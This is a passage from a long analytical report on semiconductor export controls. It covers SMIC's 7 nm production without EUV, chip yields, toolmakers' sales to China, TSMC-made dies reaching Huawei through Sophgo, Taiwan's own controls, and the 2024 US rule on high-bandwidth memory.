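For quadruple patterning, the fab treats the walls as new starting lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, which gives four walls for every printed line. Ahmad and Wagner found signs of this in SMIC's newest process. Its fins follow a grid of about 32 nm across the whole die, which fits a pattern printed at 128 nm, a spacing an immersion scanner can print easily, and then halved twice. The finest wires, 32.5 nm apart, also appear to be made with quadruple patterning, while the next two layers of wiring, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning.

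The walls grow on the sides of existing lines, so the thickness of the film sets their spacing and the scanner does not have to place a second set. But the method produces only long parallel lines, and a circuit needs many of them cut short. Michael Lercel of ASML said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that double patterning reaches 38 nm only for plain lines, and that anything else takes more exposures. Each extra exposure has to be aligned with the right line, so overlay still matters.

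### The cost in steps and time

Each extra pass through the scanner requires another round of coating, baking, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, often dozens of steps in all. Printing a layer twice therefore doubles its lithography cost and takes up time on many other machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*.

Semiconductor Engineering reported that ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion scanners and 9 with EUV. This apparently covers only the finest layers, because a Samsung manager expected 80 to 85 masks in total at 7 nm without EUV, compared with 60 at 14 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*. ASML also claimed that some 7 nm layers might need 13 passes. It was promoting EUV at the time, so its numbers are probably too high.

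Wafers take longer to finish when they need more masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* forecast that a 7 nm wafer would spend 80 to 85 days in the fab at about one day per mask layer, twice as long as a 28 nm wafer. At 1.5 days per layer, the 7 nm wafer would take about four months. These forecasts predate large-scale 7 nm production, and SMIC's cycle times are not public. Long cycles also slow learning, because engineers who change an early step must wait months to see whether more dies work.

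Multi-patterning also reduces the number of wafers each scanner can finish, because the machine must make second and third exposures. A fab without EUV therefore needs more scanners for the same output. It can partly make up for their lower resolution by buying more of them, which export rules allow if they limit the quality of scanners but not the number a country may buy.

Engineers at the time expected multi-patterning to reach its limit at about 5 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* described quadruple patterning as necessary for 7 nm and eightfold patterning, which almost everyone in the industry dreaded, as possibly necessary for 5 nm. SMIC has so far advanced beyond its first 7 nm processes without eightfold patterning.

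### What the teardowns found

A teardown laboratory buys a finished product, cuts through the chip and measures its layers under an electron microscope. The laboratory can then identify the process that made the chip, but not how many faulty dies the fab discarded.

Huawei used TSMC to make its phone processors until late 2020, when American controls cut off the supply. It then bought processors from the American firm Qualcomm, which could sell it only 4G versions. At the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without saying what its processor could do. TechInsights took one apart and found a Kirin 9000s chip, made by SMIC at 7 nm, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). SMIC had used N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. It was the most advanced process without EUV that TechInsights had found in commercial use at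 a Chinese foundry like SMIC (TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*).

Huawei also moved production of its accelerators to SMIC. Its Ascend 910B, which first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, is believed to use the N+2 process.

Huawei's next two flagship phone chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, also used N+2. The Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 series, was the first to use a newer process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as N+3, an improved 7 nm process that was still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

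Ahmad and Wagner calculated that N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6, TSMC's mature 7 nm-class process, which uses EUV. SMIC had made the basic building block of its circuits 9.5% smaller in each direction than in N+2, which saves about 18% of the area. Besides multi-patterning, SMIC used tighter layouts. Each transistor has only two fins, the electrical contact to the gate sits directly above the transistor instead of beside it, and neighbouring blocks share a narrower strip of insulation.

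SMIC's finest wires are closer together than the 36 nm Intel uses in its newest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves call that comparison cherry-picked. Wire spacing in one layer is a poor measure of a whole process. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing. Some of the measurements are based on a few cuts through single chips, and Ahmad and Wagner treat the smallest measurements as approximate.

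They think a successor, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV. SMIC would have to move more layers from double to quadruple patterning. Each change looks feasible by itself, but together they would make N+4 harder, slower and more expensive to develop than N+3.

### How many of the dies work

Every added step is another chance for a defect. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is:

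yield = exp(−area × defect density)

At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the Ascend 910C's logic die, which Epoch AI gives as about 665 mm² (6.65 cm²), would have a yield of exp(−1.33), or about 26%. The Ascend 950's 400 mm² die would have a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%, and a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 mm², would reach 76%.

Ignoring losses at the wafer's edge, the yield is also the share of the wafer's area that ends up in working dies. At this defect density, Huawei's smaller die gives about 70% more working silicon per wafer. The formula also helps explain how SMIC used its 7 nm lines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that SMIC gave accelerators a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

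The formula underestimates how many accelerators are usable, because they contain many identical cores and a designer can switch off the faulty ones and sell the chip with the rest. Huawei's first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, had 30 to 32 active cores, while the SMIC-made 910B has 20 to 25. CSET thinks it likely that either SMIC's yields were so low that Huawei had to disable cores, or Huawei designed a die with fewer cores to fit more dies on each wafer.

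Estimates of yields vary widely. Press reports in September 2024 put the 910C's yield at 20% and the 910B's at 50%, according to DIGITIMES. It adds that Huawei has since doubled the 910C's yield, which would make it about 40%, and is aiming for 60%. A Financial Times report that TrendForce summarised describes 60% as normal for chips of this type. But TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the bank Mizuho still estimated about 30% in May 2025. For a 665 mm² die, a 20% yield corresponds to about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 30% to about 0.18, 40% to about 0.14, and the 60% target to less than 0.08.

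The yield estimates probably differ partly because people are counting different things. A 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package, so 20% and 50% can hardly both be die yields for the same process. The lower figure may refer to finished packages. Industry sources told the think tank CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Many 910Cs also contain dies from TSMC, so the product's yield is a poor measure of SMIC's.

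In translation, a Korean report on the 910B can mean either that four in five chips were unusable or that four in five had some flaw and might still be sold with cores switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* could not determine which was meant, but doubted the first because a 20% yield would make production uneconomic.

None of these numbers comes from data published by SMIC or Huawei. They support little more than the view that SMIC's yields on large dies were poor in 2024 and improved afterwards. For N+3 there is only a TechInsights analyst's expectation of "significant yield challenges" because of the very closely spaced wires, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

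### Licences for SMIC's suppliers

SMIC could keep buying American machines after BIS listed it in December 2020, because BIS set a presumption of licence denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below.

Multi-patterning leaves very little in that category. A fab can reach 7 nm largely by making more use of the same types of scanner, deposition machine and etching machine that make 28 or 14 nm chips. EUV scanners are the obvious exception, but SMIC could not get those anyway. Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had warned that the wording might result in few or no restrictions on SMIC. He repeated the point in the committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024).

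The early licensing figures support his account. Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved about 90% of applications to supply SMIC, granting 188 licences worth more than $41 billion (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021)). By McCaul's count, it denied fewer than 1%. Presumably most of the others were still pending, or BIS had returned them without a decision.

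Actual deliveries must have been far below the $41 billion ceiling on what suppliers could ship, because all Chinese customers together bought only about $23 billion of products and services from the five big toolmakers in 2022.

BIS later grew somewhat stricter, but still approved more than half of the applications in the two sets of data that the House Select Committee on the CCP published. One set covers the toolmaker with 196 applications, described earlier. The other covers a toolmaker that applied 66 times between January 2021 and September 2024. BIS approved 39 of these applications and denied 5. The committee thinks these licences were very likely not for the most advanced machines. But many machines work equally well on old and new processes, so a licence for a less advanced machine could still help a 7 nm line.

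### The House Select Committee's investigation

The House Select Committee on the CCP opened its investigation in November 2024 by asking the five big toolmakers for their sales data. In February 2025 it publicly criticised Lam for failing to provide documents, though it later said all five had cooperated. It published its findings on 7 October 2025.

The data cover the companies' financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Staff showed each company the findings about it and incorporated some of its comments, but the committee did not audit the figures. The financial years do not match exactly, and Applied Materials defined its sales to restricted firms differently from the others. Still, no other public source uses the sellers' own records to show who bought the machines.

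Chinese customers spent $38 billion with five makers of chipmaking equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). Chinese state-owned enterprises accounted for $26.2 billion of that, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% each for ASML and Applied Materials. The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not allege any.

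Some toolmakers told the committee that the jump came from clearing a backlog. They said customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to deliver Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This could explain part of the increase, but not why Chinese customers had ordered so much.

Five firms on US restriction lists were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the toolmakers: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three firms that the committee links to Huawei. These lists include the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a Treasury list that limits investment, neither of which requires exporters to get a licence.

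The dates on which firms were listed matter even more. The United States added SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn to the Entity List only in December 2024, after they had bought most of these machines. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion to firms that were already restricted, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and the three American companies together $786 million. These sales total about $5 billion, or 13% of the $38 billion. Firms listed by February 2025, including those listed after their purchases, accounted for 45% of the Chinese revenue of four of the toolmakers over three years.

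Lam's sales to firms that were restricted at the time of sale fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all firms that were on the lists by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new companies had taken the place of the restricted ones. The revenue totals are consistent with this but cannot prove it.

### Buying ahead of the rules

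Sales of ASML's scanners shifted towards China faster than sales of any other product the committee examined in detail. The table shows China's share of those sales, by number of machines.

| Type of scanner | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, about 250 of them to China. The machines sold to China cost less than the EUV scanners ASML sold elsewhere, so China accounted for only 36% of its revenue.

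Chinese buyers' orders closely followed the export-control thresholds. Orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which needed a Dutch licence from September 2023, fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most of the buyers could still get, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield.

The buyers said the machines were for older processes, which is plausible because the NXT:1980i is also a normal choice for a 28 nm fab. The committee says only that the buyers "could be diverting" some of the machines to advanced production, and it gives no example of a scanner that was diverted.

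Chinese companies also had time to prepare, because governments signalled restrictions in advance and then imposed them months apart. In the sequence Patel and colleagues describe, the United States announces a rule that exempts Japanese and Dutch companies, and their governments follow six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese fabs place rush orders for years' worth of machines. Japanese toolmakers can charge extra for fast delivery, while their American competitors are shut out.

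Even rumours of restrictions can prompt companies to stockpile tools. The memory maker CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List in 2024 and bought several years' worth of tools, but BIS never listed it. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion on a network of its own fabs. Patel and colleagues estimate that this made it the world's fourth-largest equipment buyer.

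### Whether the controls failed or never covered these tools

The dates suggest that SMIC could make its first 7 nm chips because governments had not restricted the machines it needed, rather than because export controls on machines do not work. SMIC was shipping such chips in 2022, before the October rule and before any Dutch or Japanese limit on immersion scanners. Until that October, the main machine SMIC could not buy was the EUV scanner, and chipmakers had known for years that 7 nm was possible without one. The Mate 60 Pro went on sale in the same week that the first Dutch limit took effect, so the limit came too late to affect its chip.

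Sales of controlled goods fell where governments imposed strict controls. China has no EUV scanners from ASML, and the three American toolmakers sold 56% less to restricted firms in 2024 than in 2022. The committee credits the controls with "some success" because China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020. The committee wants to restrict much more, so it would have had good reason to play down that success.

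Falling sales of one machine do not necessarily mean fewer chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to restricted firms while American companies lost sales to them. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the NXT:1980i could still be shipped even to certain SMIC facilities, and they expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow quickly.

SMIC's N+3 process is the best evidence that the controls failed to stop the company from advancing with tools it already had. SMIC brought N+3 to market three years after the United States barred American toolmakers from supplying or servicing advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC used equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. That is difficult to confirm, since Chinese fabs could buy ASML's best immersion scanners until late 2023. If it is true, stopping all sales in 2022 would not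 have prevented N+3, because SMIC already had the machines it needed. Only the loss of parts and servicing could have affected those machines.

The controls did delay Huawei and hold back the performance of its accelerators. CSET estimates that after losing TSMC as its manufacturer in 2020, Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its accelerator and have it made in China. The 910B was rated at 400 trillion operations a second, up from 320 trillion for its predecessor, but a quarter of that gain came from a change in how Huawei counted. By comparison, Nvidia tripled the performance of its accelerators between the A100 and the H100.

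On balance, SMIC reached 7 nm more because controls were absent than because they failed. Denying it EUV machines made its chips slower to produce and probably much more expensive, and such a ban could do little more at this node. The years after 2022 are harder to judge, because American rules tightened while Dutch and Japanese machines kept arriving.

SMIC may not remain the only Chinese foundry with this technology. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker. Rules that name specific fabs would then have to cover each new factory before it bought its machines.

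## Taiwan: closing its foundries to Chinese AI chips, 2020 to 2026

SMIC supplied only some of the dies in Huawei's accelerators. Many, and probably most, of the dies in the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 came from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020, but Huawei obtained the dies through an intermediary. Most later rules for Taiwanese foundries were a response to that failure.

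### How American law reached a factory in Taiwan

The United States put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could legally make Huawei's chips for another 16 months. The listing applied only to goods under American jurisdiction. That included products made abroad only if controlled American parts made up enough of their value, or if they met the conditions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which then covered only certain sensitive goods. TSMC's chips for Huawei evidently met neither test.

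BIS therefore wrote a broader version of the FDPR for Huawei, effective 15 May 2020. The text, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), connects a chip made in Taiwan to American technology in four steps:

1. An American company owns technology or software of a type the rule names, such as the know-how for building an etching machine.
2. A toolmaker uses it to build a machine. The machine is then a "direct product" of American technology, even if the toolmaker builds it outside the United States.
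3. TSMC installs the machine in Taiwan. If the machine is essential to making a chip, it counts as a "major component" of the plant.
4. TSMC uses the plant to make a chip that Huawei designed, knowing that the chip is going to Huawei. TSMC now needs an American licence to ship it.

BIS interpreted "essential" to cover equipment used at any stage of production, including testing, so a single American testing machine at the end of the line could bring a factory's whole output under the rule. TSMC could hardly avoid this by replacing its American machines, because American companies lead in equipment for most of the steps.

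After the fourth step, Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on 17 August with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which covers a chip "no matter from whose design". A foundry now needs a licence if it knows that the chip will go into anything Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the sale in any role. An industry association asked BIS to exempt older chips, such as radio components at 28 nm and coarser, but BIS wanted to review every transaction. It presumes that it will deny a licence, but judges chips that support only 4G or older networks case by case. Qualcomm's later sales of 4G processors to Huawei are consistent with this exception.

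TSMC could finish wafers already in production on 15 May if it shipped them by 14 September. In July its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that TSMC had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after the deadline (Caixin Global, 2020).

The August rule is very broad, but it depends on what the foundry knows. American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a foundry may not ignore obvious warning signs. A customer that lies convincingly can still get chips made for Huawei without the foundry realising it.

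The October 2022 rules added a second barrier, based on the chip rather than the buyer. Since then, TSMC has needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. A Chinese company ordering accelerators for Huawei would therefore have to mislead TSMC about both the final user and the chip's performance.

### Sophgo's orders and the teardowns

According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Xiamen chip designer Sophgo ordered the wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources who described a similar pattern, in which a third party orders the chips for Huawei and has them shipped back.

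TechInsights discovered the diversion when it took apart an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models, and found a die made by TSMC inside the card's Ascend 910B processor. Asia Times dates the TechInsights report on the processor to 9 October 2024. Two days later, TSMC found that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP (Fortune, 2024). TSMC stopped shipments to that customer and notified the American and Taiwanese governments.

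The teardown could show who made the die, but not who ordered it. The link to Sophgo comes from two people familiar with the American investigation, who told Reuters that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo (Claims Journal, 2025). Sophgo said it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" (Sun, 2024, *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*). Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining equipment named in the same reports, also denied doing business with Huawei. The American government nonetheless put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

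Huawei is very unlikely to have been using dies it bought legally before the 2020 deadline, because the 910B first appeared in technical documents two years later. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, alongside South Korean memory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A few samples cannot establish what share of all Ascend chips contained TSMC dies. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) go further, writing that every 910B and 910C that the American government, TechInsights and others acquired contained TSMC dies.

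### Where the figure of 2.9 million dies comes from

The first widely reported number, which was lower, appeared in March 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. According to the passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials had told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. On 8 April Reuters quoted Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, who estimated that there were nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and thought they had probably gone to Huawei.

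The exact figure of 2.9 million appeared eight days later, in the article by Patel, Nishball and Xie. They wrote that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. They also estimated that Sophgo had paid about $500 million for the wafers. Later accounts often repeat these numbers. In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee cited this article when it wrote that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies, so the letter adds no independent evidence.

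The two estimates can be checked against each other. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each working die cost about $172. A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 80 dies of the Ascend's size, 665 mm². If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, an assumed but realistic price, TSMC would have needed a yield of about 72%, which is plausible for a process it had been running since 2018. With only 2 million dies, the same calculation gives a yield of 50%, which seems low for TSMC. This slightly favours the higher count, provided the $500 million figure is right.

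In a later article, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would need about 2 million dies, not counting any lost in packaging. The TSMC dies could have covered most or all of Huawei's output in both years, while SMIC was still expanding production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026.

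### The investigation and the possible fine

The Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. For $500 million in wafers, the maximum is $1 billion, in line with what Reuters' sources said in April 2025, that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", but Reuters had reported only that it could be. The House Select Committee still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

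A settlement could be much smaller. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate settled with BIS for $300 million, about 27% of its more than $1.1 billion in sales to Huawei. At the same ratio, TSMC would pay less than $140 million.

TSMC says it obeys the law, has not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and is cooperating with the investigation. Heim argued, however, that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for any company headquartered in China, because the chip was clearly meant for AI and might be passed on to a firm like Huawei. If he is right, TSMC could have refused the order without knowing about Huawei's role.

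Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei kept using shell companies at TSMC after the Sophgo case. They think TSMC makes the switches that connect Huawei's accelerators and, on its 5 nm process, a Huawei data-centre processor. They present this as a belief, not a documented case. Although these chips are not accelerators, having TSMC make them would free capacity at SMIC to make more dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

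### From a halt on orders to a presumption

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips made at 7 nm or finer to Chinese customers. TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would stop making their most advanced designs from 13 November, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. It could still make processors for Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi.

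BIS followed with a general rule, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, in January 2025. Foundries must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm generation or finer is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence for export anywhere in the world. They can avoid the licence requirement if the chip's designer is on a list of approved companies or has been through a vetting procedure, or if the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors and either the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the count. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

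The estimated transistor count is the area of the logic dies multiplied by the transistor density of the process. At the density of TSMC's N6 process (107.7 million transistors per square millimetre), the rule would treat chips of different sizes as follows.

| Package | Logic area | Estimated transistors | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030 | 140 mm² | 15 billion | Yes |
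| Largest package that passes | 278 mm² | 30 billion | Just |
| One die the size of the Ascend 910B's | 665 mm² | 72 billion | No |
| Two such dies, as in the Ascend 910C | 1,330 mm² | 143 billion | No |

Earlier rules relied on a chip's performance and final user, and a customer could lie about both. Lying about the transistor count is much harder, because the foundry knows the size of every die it makes and the density of its own process. The rule also adds up the transistors on all the dies in a package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by splitting an accelerator into smaller pieces. The choice of packaging company therefore matters too, because a foundry that ships bare dies to an unknown company cannot be sure how many will end up in one product.

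### The gap left by the AI Diffusion Rule

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule sets out which chips foundries must presume are restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published the same week. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working "in tandem". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and stop enforcing it. The announcement left it unclear whether foundries still needed the licences.

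A company in Singapore might order 7 nm dies, each measuring 400 mm² and containing about 43 billion transistors. If the presumption still applies, TSMC needs a licence unless the company is approved or vetted. If the presumption has lapsed, TSMC may need a licence only if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the dies are going to China.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced AI chips even when they buy through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reported an objection from Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, that foundries still had no duty to check more closely who their customers really were. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the lapse had recreated the conditions that let Huawei divert its chips. She noted that BIS had posted a later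 set of answers under a file name referring to the foundry rule, then renamed the file.

The House committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also asked BIS to act but described the problem less severely. He called it an ambiguity and wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified in July that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still violate American controls. Neither letter identifies a new diversion. The danger now seems to be more that a foundry could stop checking and later cite the unclear law than that TSMC has already done so.

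### Taiwan's own controls

Until 2025 Taiwan relied largely on American law to keep its foundries from supplying Huawei. In June of that year its International Trade Administration added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to its own list of restricted buyers, in an update that covered 601 entities from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to export controlled high-technology goods to buyers on the list.

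The listing had little effect on TSMC's sales to Huawei, which American rules had already banned. It matters more for smaller Taiwanese companies that supply fabs with materials, equipment and construction services. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that several were helping to build fabs linked to Huawei in China. The listing also gives Taiwanese officials their own legal basis for restricting sales if American policy changes. Enforcement still depends on companies recognising who is behind an order. Sophgo, for example, was not on Taiwan's list when it placed its orders.

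Taiwan also limits which manufacturing processes its chipmakers may use abroad. For years it has allowed them to build advanced fabs in China only with technology at least one generation behind their best in Taiwan. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government clearer powers to refuse investments abroad on national security grounds. Officials later described a stricter "N-2" policy, which requires TSMC's overseas plants to stay two generations behind. The policy also covers the United States, where TSMC announced a further $100 billion of investment in March 2025, including five chip facilities.

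A 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act made it a crime to steal "core" technologies for foreign use, with prison terms of up to 12 years, and the government later added chip manufacturing at 14 nm and finer to the list of these technologies. In March 2025 investigators said that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as cover to open an office in Taiwan and recruit engineers. SMIC was one of 11 Chinese firms they were investigating for poaching staff.

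The best-known prosecution involved a Japanese company rather than a Chinese one. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with taking secrets of its 2 nm process. One had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, and prosecutors said he wanted the information to help the firm sell more etching machines to TSMC. They asked for up to 14 years in prison for him. In December they also charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. The case is a sign that Taiwan is protecting TSMC's lead over everyone, including its allies' companies, as well as keeping technology from China.

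TSMC's plant in Nanjing shows the limits of Taiwan's control. It makes chips at 16 nm and coarser, far behind TSMC's best, but depends on American machines and parts. Until the end of 2025, suppliers could ship these under a standing American authorisation. BIS then withdrew it, and TSMC said in January 2026 that it had received a one-year licence. This allowed the plant to keep running through 2026 without a separate licence for each supplier, but its supply for 2027 depends on another American decision.

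### Does dependence on TSMC protect Taiwan?

Taiwanese leaders have a further reason to keep the best factories at home. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield". The argument is that a war would stop production at TSMC, so China would lose chips that its economy needs, and other countries would have a strong interest in preventing the war. Capturing the factories would help China little, because the toolmakers would probably stop servicing them.

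Critics of the controls reply that the shield deters China only while China has something to lose. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that letting China depend on TSMC is safer than shutting it out. Once American rules bar Chinese companies from having accelerators made in Taiwan, an attack no longer deprives China of that supply, but it would still deprive Nvidia and other American designers of theirs. The ban also pushes China to build a replacement. The Council on Foreign Relations, which defends the controls, notes that the ban forces all production of Chinese AI chips into fabs within China. If those fabs succeed, a war that destroyed TSMC could leave China better supplied than its rivals.

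This reply is valid but limited, because the ban covers only a small part of what China gets from Taiwan. TSMC can still make phone processors and many other chips for Chinese customers, and Chinese electronics factories assemble products full of Taiwanese components for export. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2020, so the controls have probably sped up a shift away from Taiwan that would have happened anyway. A complete ban on Chinese orders would weaken the shield far more than the existing ban on accelerators.

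Both sides may also overestimate how much chips matter to a decision for war. Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders would also have to weigh the risk of military defeat and of fighting the United States. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight it gives to losing TSMC. The shield's effect on Washington is easier to see. TSMC's move to Arizona could weaken that effect, because the United States would lose less from a shutdown of the Taiwanese factories if the company made more of its advanced chips in America.

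## South Korea: memory for AI chips and Korean factories in China, 2022 to 2026

The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC could not work as accelerators without HBM, and most of the foreign HBM that reached China came from Samsung. Samsung and SK Hynix also make a large part of their ordinary memory in China, in factories that need American machines. The US government therefore controls both what the two companies may sell to Chinese customers and what equipment they may install in their factories there.

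### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM begins as DRAM. A memory maker produces the DRAM wafers with the usual cycle of coating, printing and etching, then adds several steps that ordinary memory does not need:

1. An etching machine cuts thousands of deep, narrow holes into the silicon of each die. Deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, will carry signals and power between the layers.
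2. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down its back until only about 50 micrometres of silicon remain, less than the thickness of most human hairs. This exposes the lower ends of the copper wires.
3. A cutting machine separates the thinned wafer into dies, and the manufacturer tests them and discards the faulty ones.
4. A bonding machine stacks the good dies on a base die, which connects the memory to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.
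5. The manufacturer tests the finished stack and ships it to the company that will package it beside the logic die.

Stacking is hard to copy because the losses multiply. Silicon this thin cracks and warps easily, and a particle or an air gap between two layers can break a connection. Testing the dies beforehand removes most of the bad ones, but it cannot prevent damage during bonding. If every layer has the same chance of surviving and one failure ruins the stack, the yield is:

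stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 54% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The success rates are illustrative, but they show why a newcomer can make a few working stacks long before it can make them cheaply. The gap also widens as layers are added, and the industry already plans 20-layer stacks, according to Epoch AI.

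Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience and are now building their own lines for vertical wiring and stacking. Patel and colleagues say the newest bonding machines from the South Korean toolmaker Hanmi are restricted, but think this matters little because older machines can do the work more slowly at a similar cost. The Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass-producing HBM2, an old generation, in 2024, though Geopolitical Monitor considers its yields uncertain.

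### The HBM control of 2 December 2024

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by itself, although the United States restricted finished accelerators that contained it. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to HBM itself in its rule of 2 December 2024. It reasoned that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, so withholding it would slow China's attempt to make its own advanced AI chips.

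The rule covers any memory with a bandwidth density (the stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For a hypothetical 100 mm² stack, the limit would be 200 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 gets 8,000 gigabytes per second from eight stacks, or 1,000 from each, which would be five times that limit. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the rule's threshold. A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid, because a chip designer could have used more stacks that were smaller and slower.

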